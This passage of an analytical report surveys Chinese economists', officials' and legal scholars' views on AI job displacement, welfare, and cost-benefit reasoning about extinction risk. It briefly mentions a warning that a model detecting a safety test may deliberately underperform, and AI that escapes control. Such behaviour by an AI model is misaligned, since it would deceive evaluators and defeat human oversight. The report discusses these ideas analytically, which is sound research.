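- **Non-contributory pensions.** All older people would receive the same basic pension, including those who never paid into the scheme.
- **Broader income support.** The minimum living allowance, China's benefit for poor households, would reach more people and pay them more.

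Cai uses universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as a reference point for these reforms, but he does not call for China to introduce it outright in the Study Times article. He wants all three proposals to loosen the link between what people earn and what they individually produce.

The plan depends on AI making the country much richer. In his 2024 essay, Cai openly assumes that AI will eventually raise labour productivity by an unprecedented amount. But jobs may disappear years before the money to replace the lost wages arrives.

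Expanding welfare is also politically difficult. Xi Jinping has warned of "the idleness-breeding trap of welfarism", and in a 2021 speech criticised Latin American welfare states for producing lazy people with unearned incomes, as Sheehan recounts. In 2024 Cai called for a "Chinese-style welfare state". In his article for the Party School's newspaper, he avoids that phrase and says the system should become more inclusive "within appropriate limits", but his proposals there still go well beyond anything the leadership has promised.

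### Jiang Xiaojuan's case for scrutiny and a tax

Jiang Xiaojuan, an economist and former deputy secretary-general of the State Council, wants the government to intervene earlier, when companies decide how to use AI. At the Boao Forum, an annual conference on Hainan island, she argued that officials should scrutinise AI that replaces workers without improving a service or helping the environment. She said this should not be left to markets alone: "When [technology] causes extreme harm to people, the government must step in." The next day Xue Lan, the policy scholar from Tsinghua, called for clear "red lines" on AI applications, according to Ji, in *Job fears, security risks spark call for Chinese government 'red lines'*.

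Jiang's test would be hard to apply because almost any company could claim some improvement in service. A hospital that automates its switchboard, for example, may cut jobs but also answer calls faster. The test works best in the extreme case where customers get the same thing as before and only the wage bill changes.

In June 2026 Jiang suggested an "AI substitution tax" to help pay for a stronger safety net, as reported in Caixin's *Former Chinese Official Proposes ‘AI Tax’ to Buffer Job Shocks* (2026). She argued that earlier machines assisted people but modern AI can act by itself, so its effect on jobs is unprecedented. She wanted governments to put safety nets ahead of investing more in AI.

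Such a tax could correct the incentive problem Cai describes by making it less profitable to replace a worker. But tax officials would have to know when software has replaced a worker, which is fairly easy if a company dismisses fifty people and installs the software the same week, but much harder if it just stops hiring.

### A freeze on entry-level hiring

Zhang Dandan, a professor at Peking University's National School of Development, said in an interview for Caixin's *AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs* (2026) that employers mostly prefer to freeze or reduce outside recruitment rather than dismiss existing staff. Overall employment and unemployment rates therefore remain stable. Even when companies made small layoffs, many of the workers quickly found new jobs.

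This judgement was about the world labour market, and an interview is weak evidence for it. Zhang has also studied how exposed Chinese occupations are to language models, and not all of her findings are negative. *How is AI reshaping the employment market?* (Zhang and Li, 2025) finds that mismatches between workers' education and their jobs are getting worse in China as a whole but easing in the occupations most exposed to AI. Her co-author, Li Qiang, is a vice president of Zhaopin, a large recruitment platform.

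Studies of job advertisements give a better idea of whether AI is making it harder for beginners to find work. *生成式人工智能与企业劳动力需求结构分化* (He and Li, 2026) examines Chinese online advertisements from 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. It uses difference-in-differences, a method that compares how two groups change over the same period. If advertisements for routine office jobs fell by 30% and those for other jobs by 20%, for instance, the ten-point difference would be the estimated effect of AI.

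Recruitment shrank markedly more for routine occupations than for non-routine ones. The effect was stronger for posts that required no experience, which fits Zhang's account. Advertised pay rose, but so did competition for jobs.

In *大语言模型对劳动力需求的影响*, Liao, Guo and Zhao (2026) compared listed companies in the year before and the year after Chinese language models appeared. Afterward, the companies offered higher salaries but asked for more education and experience. The change was larger at companies with more resources. Good jobs could therefore pay more but be harder for graduates without experience to get.

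Both studies cover a period when China's economy was emerging from the COVID-19 lockdowns, so a downturn that hit routine office work especially hard could look like an effect of AI. OpenAI also didn't officially offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so its release date is a rough guide to when Chinese employers began using such tools. Online job advertisements provide little information about workers who find jobs through relatives or at a factory gate.

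A much larger study suggests that counting lost jobs may miss part of the change. *AI 时代的中国劳动力市场*, published by ShanghaiTech University, draws on 743 million recruitment records from 2022 to April 2026 and breaks 1,267 occupations into their tasks. The researchers conclude that AI mainly splits up and recombines tasks rather than eliminating whole jobs. For example, an accounting firm might still employ juniors but ask them to check a machine's work instead of preparing the accounts. The juniors it hires would benefit, though it may need fewer of them.

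### Economists who think the fears are overdone

Zhang Jie, an economist at Renmin University, sees no need to magnify anxiety about AI replacing workers. In Beijing Daily's *防范对劳动力市场产生短期巨大冲击* (2026), he points to the Chinese state's ability to set the pace of technological change, its education reforms, and the growth of tourism and other services that can absorb workers. In the long run, he expects people to leave repetitive work for science, culture and personal services.

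Zhang Jie still expects a severe short-term shock, and says that the internet's main power was to connect, whereas AI's is to replace. He thinks the risk is manageable if technology changes gradually enough for workers to move to other industries or learn new skills. He and Cai therefore disagree largely about how fast the technology will change and how well the state can respond.

Other optimists point to history and forecasts. In January 2026 the commentator Qiu Chaoyi wrote on the news site Huanqiu that steam engines, assembly lines and factory robots had each raised fears of mass unemployment and then created many new jobs. Qiu added that Chinese cities had gained 12.67 million new jobs in 2025. Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI* reports that Gong Piming, a researcher at a state planning think tank, cites a World Economic Forum forecast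 that the world will gain 170 million jobs and lose up to 92 million by 2030.

Cai accepts that the number of jobs may grow in the end but asks who will get them, which such totals don't show. Some of the reassurance also has a political purpose. Sheehan describes a series of state press articles telling the public not to panic, including one in Science and Technology Daily arguing that anxiety about technology must be controllable too. Economists may sincerely agree with this message, but editors have a reason to favour economists who do.

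### Why the worry came late

In a small ranking exercise run by Sheehan, job loss rose from near the bottom of Chinese policy specialists' concerns in early 2024 to near the top in early 2026. Sheehan thinks they were less worried earlier because China's past growth had led people to expect that displaced workers would find something better if the economy kept growing. Income per person had multiplied roughly twenty-five times between 1980 and 2020, and a senior official aged sixty had watched whole industries vanish while most people became far richer.

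This explanation is plausible but hard to prove. It requires only that Chinese officials had seen disruption usually turn out well, not that they were more tolerant of suffering than Western officials. China's ageing population gave them another reason for optimism, since machines could do jobs that there would be too few workers to fill.

After lockdowns ended in late 2022, China's leaders promised a recovery that never fully reached ordinary wage earners. Young people could not find jobs, and some workers had their pay cut or stopped getting promoted. In these conditions, a new technology seemed more likely to threaten people's current jobs than to lead them to better ones.

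In 2024 the technology company Baidu was expanding its driverless taxi service, Radish Run, in Wuhan. In late June a local taxi company published a letter accusing technology firms of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers, a Chinese expression for taking away someone's livelihood. Most of the letter was about ride-hailing apps, which had put financial pressure on drivers for years. But the passages on driverless taxis caused an argument online, which grew after one of Baidu's cars hit a pedestrian about two weeks later.

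Several influential policy specialists independently told Sheehan that the episode made officials take job loss seriously. He also heard that drivers had organised a "strike" in which they repeatedly hailed robotaxis and cancelled at the last minute, but he found no record of it, so it may be only a rumour. Scanlon reports that, as a result of the episode, the authorities froze Baidu's approvals for new driverless vehicles and its expansion to other cities for several months.

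Scanlon argues that a dispute over one city's taxis can change national policy because the Party's legitimacy rests on rising living standards and it fears collective action, so local governments respond to grievances before they spread. An industry representative told Scanlon in November 2025 that Meituan, China's largest food delivery platform, had limited its autonomous vehicles under government pressure to protect couriers. This is a single anecdote, but it is consistent with Scanlon's explanation.

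By then people in the industry were giving warnings too. A spokesperson for the AI company DeepSeek said in November 2025 that freeing people from work entirely would "shake society to its core", according to Stephen G.'s *China on AI Job Loss*. But the anxiety is uneven. A visitor's account, jasmi.news' *notes on AI, labor, and China*, suggests that fears of losing jobs to AI were milder there than in the United States, and describes meeting robot makers who happily called their products replacements for human workers.

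### What the government has done

In August 2025 the State Council published its AI Plus plan, available in English as *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*. Scanlon cites its targets as 70% adoption of AI across key sectors by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In the plan, the council also told officials to strengthen employment risk assessments, which estimate how an AI application will affect jobs, and to steer innovation towards uses that create work. A few months later a standards group issued voluntary guidance on carrying out these assessments.

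The courts and tribunals considered whether a company may dismiss someone because AI can do the job. A Beijing company had replaced a worker surnamed Liu with an automated system, relying on a rule in Chinese labour law that allows an employer to end a contract after a "material change in objective circumstances". It lost the case in 2025. According to a state media commentary that Sheehan quotes, this was because such a change must be unforeseeable and outside the parties' control, whereas adopting AI is a business decision. An employer should first try to renegotiate the contract, retrain the worker or find them another post.

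Scanlon calls this a court ruling, but Sheehan and Geopolitechs describe it as a labour arbitration. Beijing's labour bureau published it as a model for similar disputes, which gives it influence beyond one worker's case. Sheehan guesses that the authorities value the decision because it slows layoffs and gains time.

If Zhang Dandan is right about hiring, however, the ruling does not address most of the problem, because applicants who are never hired have no contract to defend, as Liu did. The decision could even hurt applicants slightly, because employers have a reason not to hire people if they expect dismissing them later to be difficult.

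The labour ministry promised on 27 January 2026 to issue a document on AI and employment, according to Xinhua's *China to unveil policy to address AI's impact on jobs* (2026). That document is very probably the guidelines on AI and "employment-friendly" development from a higher body, the State Council's General Office, which were dated 16 October and released a week later. The labour ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission are to coordinate the work, which covers 18 tasks, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026).

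The guidelines make employment risk assessments more concrete. If a business needs official permission to enter a market and its AI project could cause a large shock to jobs, reviewers must assess that risk as part of their decision. Robotaxis would be an obvious candidate. Officials are to assess other projects as circumstances require. The guidelines set no threshold of job losses for rejecting a project.

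The General Office says companies should first use AI where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous, and officials should control its scope and pace in labour-intensive industries. It encourages companies to try an "unemployment buffer period", in which they give workers advance notice and help them find another role. Displaced workers can get retraining and, if they qualify, unemployment insurance. Officials must also add AI to their plans for preventing large-scale unemployment.

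These measures adopt much of what Cai and Jiang say about steering technology, but far less of what they say about sharing its proceeds. The guidelines contain no living wage, unconditional pension or AI substitution tax, and they encourage workers in insecure jobs to join the contributory pension scheme. Both cost and Xi's dislike of welfarism may explain these omissions. For now, the state mainly helps people find their next job, but they will not find one if Cai's second phase arrives.

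### Can harms be compensated as they arise?

The growth years encouraged a pragmatic approach to technological harm, which was to let the technology spread, see who loses, and use some of the gains to help them. This works well for a taxi driver in Wuhan who loses fares to robotaxis. The lost fares are easy to count, the city can tax the robotaxi company's revenue, and money or a comparable job makes up for most of the loss. If the city gets the first year's payment wrong, it can correct it the next year.

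Compensation works less well for a graduate whom nobody hires. No employer has taken anything from this person, and several years without experience may lower their pay for decades. Cash can replace the missing salary but not the training. If many firms stop hiring beginners, they may run short of experienced staff later, and compensating today's graduates would not fix that.

Delay can do lasting damage even when compensation eventually comes, because a delay of decades can take up someone's entire working life. Economic historians use the term "Engels' pause" for a period in early industrial Britain when output grew for decades while workers' wages hardly rose. Wang Song, an economist at the Central Party School, calls such pauses a passing phase and blames the way societies organise production rather than the machines, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's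 Impact on Jobs* (2026).

At the 2026 Bund Summit, a finance conference in Shanghai, Cai called AI's effect on employment highly uncertain but said China should prepare its institutions before the shock. A commentary in Beijing Daily, *应对人工智能就业冲击务必要“早一步”* (2026), makes a similar case using the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that people cannot foresee a technology's social effects early on, and that by the time they can, the technology is too entrenched to control easily. The writer thinks now is the best time for China to act, but would rather have workers prepare sooner than have AI slow down.

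Safety researchers use a similar argument about timing to justify slowing down. The economists can reject that conclusion because they expect the state to remain able to tax, regulate and redistribute, whatever happens to jobs. That expectation is reasonable in Cai's first phase but less certain in his second, because a government that no longer needs most people's work or income tax may have weaker reasons to look after them. This resembles the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and a generous pension would not necessarily prevent it.

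Compensation also works only if people keep control of the machines. Cai acknowledged this in 2024, when he wrote that humans were still "telling machines what to do" and called this the basis of his confidence. The living wages and pensions he proposes would help people who lose their jobs to AI that its owners control, but they would not protect anyone from AI that escapes control, and no payment could compensate for extinction.

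## What happens to cost-benefit reasoning when extinction is counted?

Nobody can compensate people for extinction afterwards, but economists can ask what people would pay beforehand to make it less likely, as they do with air pollution and dangerous roads. For AI, the amount can be very large, even if economists count only people alive today. Cost-benefit analysis alone therefore doesn't explain why an economist would write about jobs and leave out extinction.

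### What removing a 1% risk of death is worth

Cost-benefit analysis usually measures the benefit of preventing deaths with the value of a statistical life, which is the money people give up to reduce their risk of death, scaled to one expected death avoided. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. American agencies use a value of about $10 million when they write safety rules.

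The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this figure to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He multiplies $10 million by a 1% risk of death and gets $100,000 per person. America's GDP per person is about $85,000 a year, so the average American should be willing to give up more than a year's income to remove the risk. The amount is this large because it protects perhaps forty more years of life. If the risk occurs only once, sometime in the next 10 to 20 years, Jones estimates that spending 5–10% of income a year could be appropriate, before accounting for how well the spending works.

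Jones compares this with Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Americans cut back on work, travel and shopping so much that the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so similar spending could be reasonable. Jones admits that the comparison has many limits and that nobody showed 4% was the right amount. But the response to Covid-19 shows that a rich society will accept large economic losses to avoid a fairly small risk of death.

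The $100,000 is still an extrapolation. Policies usually reduce a person's risk of death by about one in 10,000, according to *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (2026), and a 1% risk is a hundred times larger. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid the small risk may not have $100,000 to avoid the large one. On the other hand, Jones leaves out future generations, and anyone who values them would pay more.

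### Would the spending pay for itself?

To estimate how much America should spend, Jones builds a model in which people divide their income between consumption and AI safety, and then face a single risk of extinction. His central assumptions are:

- The risk is 1% if nobody spends anything on safety.
- Safety spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
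- The danger arrives after ten years.

On these assumptions, Jones calculates that the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year. If the initial risk is only 0.5%, the figure falls to 8.3%. If people also care about one future generation as large as today's population, it rises to 29.5%.

Because these assumptions are guesses, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in about a third. He told Gilson (2026) that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, whereas a forum post, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, puts global spending on AI safety in 2024 at just over $100 million.

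However, the 15.8% figure is hard to reconcile with Jones's value of life. Ten years of spending at that rate would cost each American about $134,000 at today's income. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, and at $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000. The mismatch seems to arise because the equations count ten years of safety work but only one year of lost consumption. The simulations use the same equations, so their results are probably too high as well.

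A simpler test avoids this problem. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years would come to about $8,500 per person. If a life is valued at $10 million, the spending would pay for itself by lowering the risk by 0.085 percentage points, which is about a twelfth of a 1% risk. Jones also cites a survey in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If the risk were 5%, the same programme would have to remove only about a sixtieth of it.

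Nobody knows whether safety spending can reduce AI's existential risk. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raised this doubt in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (2025), his conference comments on Jones's work. He points out that the costs of fighting Covid-19 were well defined, while it is less clear what an investment in AI safety would consist of. Many proposals for making AI safer would also affect how fast companies develop it, so their cost could include lost growth.

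Jones partly answers this objection. In his model, the best level of spending is zero when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it, so he treats how well spending works as something to estimate. The objection is therefore a reason to find out which measures work. A government could start with small programmes, such as research on how to detect models that deceive their testers, and expand the ones that succeed. But it could never directly observe a fall in the chance of extinction, unlike a fall in road deaths.

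### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

Safety spending assumes that AI development goes ahead. In an earlier paper, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked when people should stop using a technology that makes them richer but might kill everyone. In the simplest version of the model, they should continue as long as:

> value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption ≤ growth rate ÷ yearly risk of extinction

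If a life is worth $10 million and the average person has forty years left, each year is worth $250,000, about six times what Jones assumes an average American consumes in a year. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Another year of AI then adds 10% to consumption, while a 1% chance of losing something worth six times consumption is equivalent to losing 6%. The gain is larger than the loss, so people should continue. If the yearly risk is 2%, the loss rises to 12% and people should stop immediately.

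Even at the lower risk, people should not continue forever. As they get richer, an extra dollar matters less and a year of life is worth more dollars. Once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the growth no longer justifies the risk. How soon this happens depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls, which economists call the curvature of utility.

With a curvature of 1, known as log utility, every doubling of consumption brings the same benefit. People should then use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a curvature of 2, a person's next doubling of consumption brings as much benefit as all later increases combined. People should then stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction.

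Jones also worked out a version in which people take a single gamble when they adopt AI. The table gives the largest risk of extinction they should accept. In the last column, AI also halves the yearly death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Curvature | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
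| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When the curvature of the utility function is 2 or more, even unlimited riches justify only a small risk, because extra money soon adds little to people's well-being. Longer life can justify more risk, because death from cancer at seventy and death in an AI catastrophe are the same kind of loss. A technology that prevents the first can therefore make up for some risk of the second.

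The choice of curvature is therefore crucial, and economists disagree about it. Lashkari argues that studies of how the value of life rises with income imply a curvature of only 0.3–0.8, which would make people even more willing to gamble than in the first row. Jones finds such low values unappealing because, at a curvature of 1 or less, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for unlimited consumption, which few would agree to.

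The speed of growth matters too. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects "weak links", the tasks that machines cannot yet do, to delay AI's economic gains. For example, clinical trials would delay new drugs. He adds that weak links may also bring the dangers sooner, because an attacker needs to break only one part of a system. If growth reached only 5% a year and the risk stayed at 1%, the simple rule would imply that Americans should stop at once.

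### Can invented probabilities guide a decision?

Jones calls the yearly risks of 1% and 2% in his earlier paper "completely made up". The estimates in the survey of AI researchers are not much more reliable, because the researchers have no record of past extinctions to learn from. Lashkari lists several biases that could distort their answers, including overconfidence and the framing of the questions, and quotes critics who think the survey was designed from the point of view of people already worried about extinction.

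Jones replies that even a 1% risk justifies large measures, so nobody has to believe in a 90% risk to act. This is a good answer for safety spending. If the true risk is 2% instead of 1%, the programme that costs 1% of GDP has to remove a twenty-fourth of the risk instead of a twelfth to justify its cost, and a government can make a reasonable decision without knowing which estimate is right. Leaving extinction out of the calculation assigns it a probability of zero, which is no better supported than either estimate.

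The answer is much weaker for the decision to stop. With log utility, raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% changes the best policy from forty years of rapid growth to an immediate halt, and no survey is precise enough to distinguish the two risks. Lashkari suggests that the model could allow for ambiguity aversion, in which people choose the policy that does best under the worst probability they consider plausible. This would usually favour caution, and it resembles the "bottom-line thinking" of Chinese policy.

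Another simplification probably makes both models underestimate how bad extinction would be. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same risk either way. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse. Extinction would also leave no survivors to rebuild.

### What the models imply for a poorer country

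Jones expects poorer people to accept more risk from AI. "Getting an extra thousand dollars is really valuable when you're poor," he told his business school's publication, Stanford GSB Insights, in *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* (2024). He was speaking about poorer nations in general, so any conclusion about China is an inference from his models.

With a curvature of 2, a year of life in a country where people consume half as much as Americans is worth 2.5 times that country's average annual consumption per person, compared with six times in the United States. For people in the poorer country, a 2% yearly risk is then equivalent to losing 5% of consumption, which is less than the 10% they gain from growth. They should continue, whereas Americans facing the same risk and growth should stop. The poorer country should stop once its consumption per person reaches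 about 86% of the American level.

An economist in such a country could therefore take extinction seriously and still favour faster development than an American colleague would, even if they agreed on how likely a disaster was and how bad it would be. But Jones's models have only one population. An AI system that escaped control in one country could kill people everywhere, so a poor country that accepted the gamble would also be exposing richer countries to it, and they would have reason to object.

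The first calculation can be redone with a Chinese estimate of the value of life. *Estimating the value of a statistical life in China* (Cao, Cai and Wang, 2023) puts it at about $690,000 for 2019, based on interviews in which 3,936 people in six cities said what they would pay to reduce their risk of dying from air pollution. Researchers still use this figure, for example in *Projected Health and Economic Benefits of Air Quality Targets in China* (2026). At that value, removing a 1% risk of death would be worth $6,900, or about half a year's income, given China's 2025 GDP per head of $13,953 (gov.cn, the central government's website). In Jones's American example it is worth just over fourteen months' income.

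Half a year's income for every person in China is still an enormous sum, but it is probably too low, because it combines a value of life from 2019 with income from 2025, and the value Chinese people put on safety has risen quickly. *Valuing mortality risk in China* (Hammitt, Geng and colleagues, 2019) reports that surveys of Chengdu residents put the value of life at about $22,000 in 2005 and $550,000 in 2016. That is about a 25-fold rise, during a period when income in the city roughly tripled.

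Other methods give higher figures. Yu (2025), in *ESSAYS ON THE VALUE OF HEALTH RISKS*, estimated a value of about $1.7 million from the extra pay Chinese workers earn in dangerous jobs. The premium car buyers pay for anti-lock brakes implied about $750,000. The table applies each value to a 1% risk.

| Source of the value | Value of a statistical life | Worth of removing a 1% risk | Share of GDP per head |
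|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies, used by Jones | $10 million | $100,000 | 118% |
| Chinese interviews (Cao and colleagues) | $690,000 | $6,900 | 49% |
| Chinese car purchases (Yu) | $750,000 | $7,500 | 54% |
| Chinese wages (Yu) | $1.7 million | $17,000 | 122% |

If we use the estimate from wages, the Chinese result is slightly higher than the American one as a share of income, and the supposed Chinese willingness to take more risk disappears. The estimates vary partly because researchers ask about different types of risk and different sizes of reduction. *Valuing mortality risk reductions in a fast-developing society* (2025), a review of 19 Chinese surveys, finds that both, along with income, are among the strongest influences on the answers. A value people gave for cleaner air may therefore be a poor guide to what they would pay to prevent an AI catastrophe.

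The Chengdu surveys also bear on the dispute over curvature. If rising income explains the whole increase, the value of life there grew about three times as fast as income in percentage terms. Under Lashkari's formula, this is consistent with a curvature of roughly 2, Jones's cautious case. Two surveys in one city are weak evidence, and attitudes to safety may have changed for other reasons. But if the pattern holds across China, people there may now be more willing than Americans to take risks for growth, and could become less willing within a generation as they get richer.

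### How Chinese economists have received this work

Chinese economists have had the chance to discuss these ideas. On 27 May 2025, Jones presented the spending paper in an online seminar at the Luohan Academy, Alibaba's research institute in Hangzhou. The academy's announcement, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* (2025), includes his abstract but doesn't report any discussion. The invitation is a sign of interest, but it doesn't show whether anyone in the audience agreed.

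A year later, ShanghaiTech University published a policy note that deals with extinction directly, *AI 对经济的影响、制度设计和经济学范式改变* (2026). It describes both of Jones's models (the comparison with Covid-19 and the one-in-three gamble). It also covers the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warning that a model which detects a safety test may deliberately underperform, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars once cheated on emissions tests. Some Chinese economists therefore write about extinction as well as growth and labour.

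The note's numbers are less carefully reported. It gives 2.5% as the largest acceptable risk at a curvature of 2, but Jones's 2023 paper gives 4.9% for rapid growth. It also attributes to him the conclusion that spending on AI safety should be at least 30 times higher, a figure that is not in his 2025 paper. Both numbers may come from later talks. More importantly, the note uses the American value of life and does not show how a Chinese one would change the result.

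Its policy chapter includes Jones's proposal to tax the advanced chips used to train AI. A tax at the first sale would be hard to avoid because only a few firms design and make such chips. It would make training more expensive, which could slow the race between laboratories, and the revenue could pay for alignment research and independent safety tests. The proposal would be awkward for China, whose developers already have trouble getting enough advanced chips, but the note does not discuss this.

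The chip tax is missing from the five proposals at the front of the note, which are the ones a busy official is most likely to read. Following the economist Daron Acemoglu, these would:

- stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers
- enforce competition law against large technology companies
- give workers rights over the data and expertise that AI learns from
- use public money to buy AI that helps nurses and teachers
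- loosen licensing rules that keep less qualified workers out of better jobs

None of them is mainly about catastrophe. The note thus treats extinction as a legitimate subject for economics but gives priority to work and competition, much as Cai Fang and Jiang Xiaojuan do.

Chinese research papers may contain even less on the subject. The model of self-learning machines by Bai and colleagues, for example, is about unemployment and inequality. A Chinese-language web search for Jones's model found no Chinese paper that extends it or adds a similar risk of catastrophe. This is weak evidence because many Chinese journals are in subscription databases that search engines cover poorly, so such a paper may well exist.

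Chinese economists could build a cost-benefit model of existential risk without giving up their usual subjects. Lashkari asks whether some existential catastrophes might not involve death, and suggests the concentration of economic and political power and mass unemployment caused by automation as examples. Cai's second phase, in which machines tend to replace all human jobs, could be modelled with a probability, a cost and a price people would pay to avoid it. The cost would be hard to estimate, because the value of a statistical life measures what people pay to stay alive, and nobody has a comparable figure for keeping a say in how society is run.

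## How do Chinese legal scholars think AI risk should be regulated?

Several prominent Chinese legal scholars want strict rules for dangerous uses of AI and light rules for the rest, and they warn that frightened legislators could hold the technology back. They disagree about whether China needs a general AI law soon, but two teams have each drafted one. The drafts include permits, provisions for humans to take over from AI systems, and a duty of value alignment. These measures could all apply to extreme risks, although the drafters mostly had other dangers in mind.

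### Ability without understanding

Sun Xiaoxia (2026), who heads a digital law institute at Zhejiang University, bases a theory of risk on the Chinese word for intelligence, zhineng (智能). In *中國人工智能立法*, an essay for a Hong Kong journal, he divides the word into zhi, or understanding, and neng, or ability. Neng is what a system can do, how fast and how well, while zhi includes reasoning, explaining, judging and correcting one's own mistakes.

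Sun thinks many of the problems with today's AI arise because systems have plenty of ability but too little understanding. They write fluently, but their judgment is unreliable, and the more human they seem, the more people overestimate them. He uses the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" to show that a system can have ability without understanding. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. People outside assume the person understands Chinese, but the person is only matching symbols.

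How dangerous a mismatch is depends on the task. A highly autonomous system that can't explain its decisions may do little harm in a video game, but Sun would not want it to diagnose patients or help a judge. A more limited system that explains itself and has clear boundaries could be acceptable in a hospital or a court. He therefore wants the law to match ability, understanding and task, and he sorts tasks into four groups:

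- In courts and schools, human judgement comes before efficiency.
- In medicine, driving and military uses, a system must meet firm standards for both ability and understanding.
- In finance and public administration, fairness, audits and proper procedure come first.
- In media and industry, efficiency can come first if companies respect copyright, accuracy and workers' rights.

Sun also expects AI to pass through four stages. At stage 0, a system has little ability or understanding. At stage 1, its ability exceeds its understanding, at stage 2 its understanding starts to catch up, and at stage 3 the two merge. He adapted the idea from a model of how people acquire skills, and he presents it as an analogy rather than a finding about machines. Regulators would change their tools as a system moved between stages. Sun names four signs of understanding: reasoning, explanation, use of knowledge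 in new fields, and awareness of one's own errors. He sets no scores that regulators could use to determine which stage a system had reached.

Sun's legal argument rests on proportionality, the principle that a restriction must be suitable, necessary and balanced against its aim. As he puts it, a regulator may not fire a cannon at a small bird. For example, if officials wanted to stop people from using AI to design pathogens, they could ban every chatbot that answers biology questions, or they could test the few models capable of helping with such designs. Testing would be less restrictive and probably about as effective, so the principle would favour it.

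Proportionality can also justify strict rules, since the principle allows more restriction when the potential harm is larger and less reversible. Sun says that because the European Union's AI Act classifies AI mainly by field of use and effect on people's rights, it may be too strict with immature systems and too lax with highly autonomous ones that create risks across many fields. Western safety researchers would probably agree with the second criticism.

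Safety researchers would be less satisfied with Sun's definition of risk, which doesn't treat a system's goals as a separate factor. An accountant who steals from the company is more dangerous if she understands the books well. Similarly, an AI system at stage 3 could have excellent judgement and use it for something its designers never intended. Sun mentions value alignment among the things the law can require, but in his theory the mismatch between ability and understanding has disappeared by stage 3, when safety researchers would be most worried.

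### Do people's fears commit a fallacy?

Sun thinks that "risk anxiety" should not lead China's AI legislation. He says many people imagine that bias, job losses, privacy leaks, unclear liability and superintelligence are bound to arrive together. He calls this a conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking that two things together are more likely than one of them alone.

Sun gives no numbers, but the charge can be tested with invented ones. Suppose each of his five risks has a 10% chance of happening and none affects the others. The chance that all five happen is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. The chance that none happens is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one happens is about 41%.

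The answer changes if the risks are connected. A sudden jump in what AI can do, for example, could make both mass unemployment and superintelligence more likely. The table includes the two extreme cases.

| How the five 10% risks are related | All five happen | At least one happens |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of one another | 0.001% | about 41% |
| Always happen together | 10% | 10% |
| Never happen together | 0% | 50% |

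Sun's charge is a good answer to anyone who thinks all of these risks are certain. It is also a fair warning to regulators who want to impose every possible duty on every product, because a music recommendation app does not carry the risks of leaking medical records, putting drivers out of work or taking over the world.

But people can worry about five things without expecting all five. A city requires fire exits and flood barriers because either disaster could happen, without predicting that both will happen at once. A person who fears only superintelligence doesn't commit the fallacy either. It is also a mistake to treat the five risks as equally serious, as the charge does. A court can compensate someone for a privacy leak, whereas a small chance of human extinction could justify large precautions even if the other four risks never materialised.

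Sun could make a better case against detailed stories of catastrophe. Ajeya Cotra's account of an AI takeover, for example, requires four steps. If each step had a 50% chance once the previous one had occurred, the chance of all four would be about 6%. Vivid details can make such a story feel more likely than it is. But a takeover could happen in other ways, so the total chance is higher than that of Cotra's version. Even 6% is about six times the risk that Charles Jones used to justify very large spending on safety.

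### Liu Yanhong and the robot citizen

Some Chinese legal scholars had lost patience with speculation about AI long before Sun's essay. Liu Yanhong (2019), then a law professor at Southeast University in Nanjing, accused her colleagues of chasing fashion in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判*, whose title calls their work anti-intellectual. She complained that they labeled old problems "AI" and made up new ones.

Some scholars asked whether robots could be legally responsible after a robot killed a worker at a Volkswagen factory in Germany in 2015. Liu replied that the machine was automatic but could not think, so the death was an ordinary industrial accident. By these scholars' reasoning, she wrote, a tractor that injured a farmer would also be a problem for AI law. Others treated theft from cash machines as an AI crime, although China had been using cash machines since 1987.

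Liu's best example is Sophia, a talking robot with a human face that received Saudi citizenship in October 2017. Sophia had told its designer that it wanted to destroy humans. Legal scholars began to debate whether robots needed rights and whether taking one apart might count as murder. Liu thought that Sophia was a publicity stunt and that its legal status was therefore a pseudo-problem.

Liu also rejected punishing machines. She argued that deleting a robot's data or destroying it is routine maintenance, and that a machine that feels less pain than an ant has no reason to fear prison. Her arguments are convincing, because if a self-driving car runs somebody over, the victim's family needs compensation from a company or its insurer, and a guilty verdict against the car would not help them.

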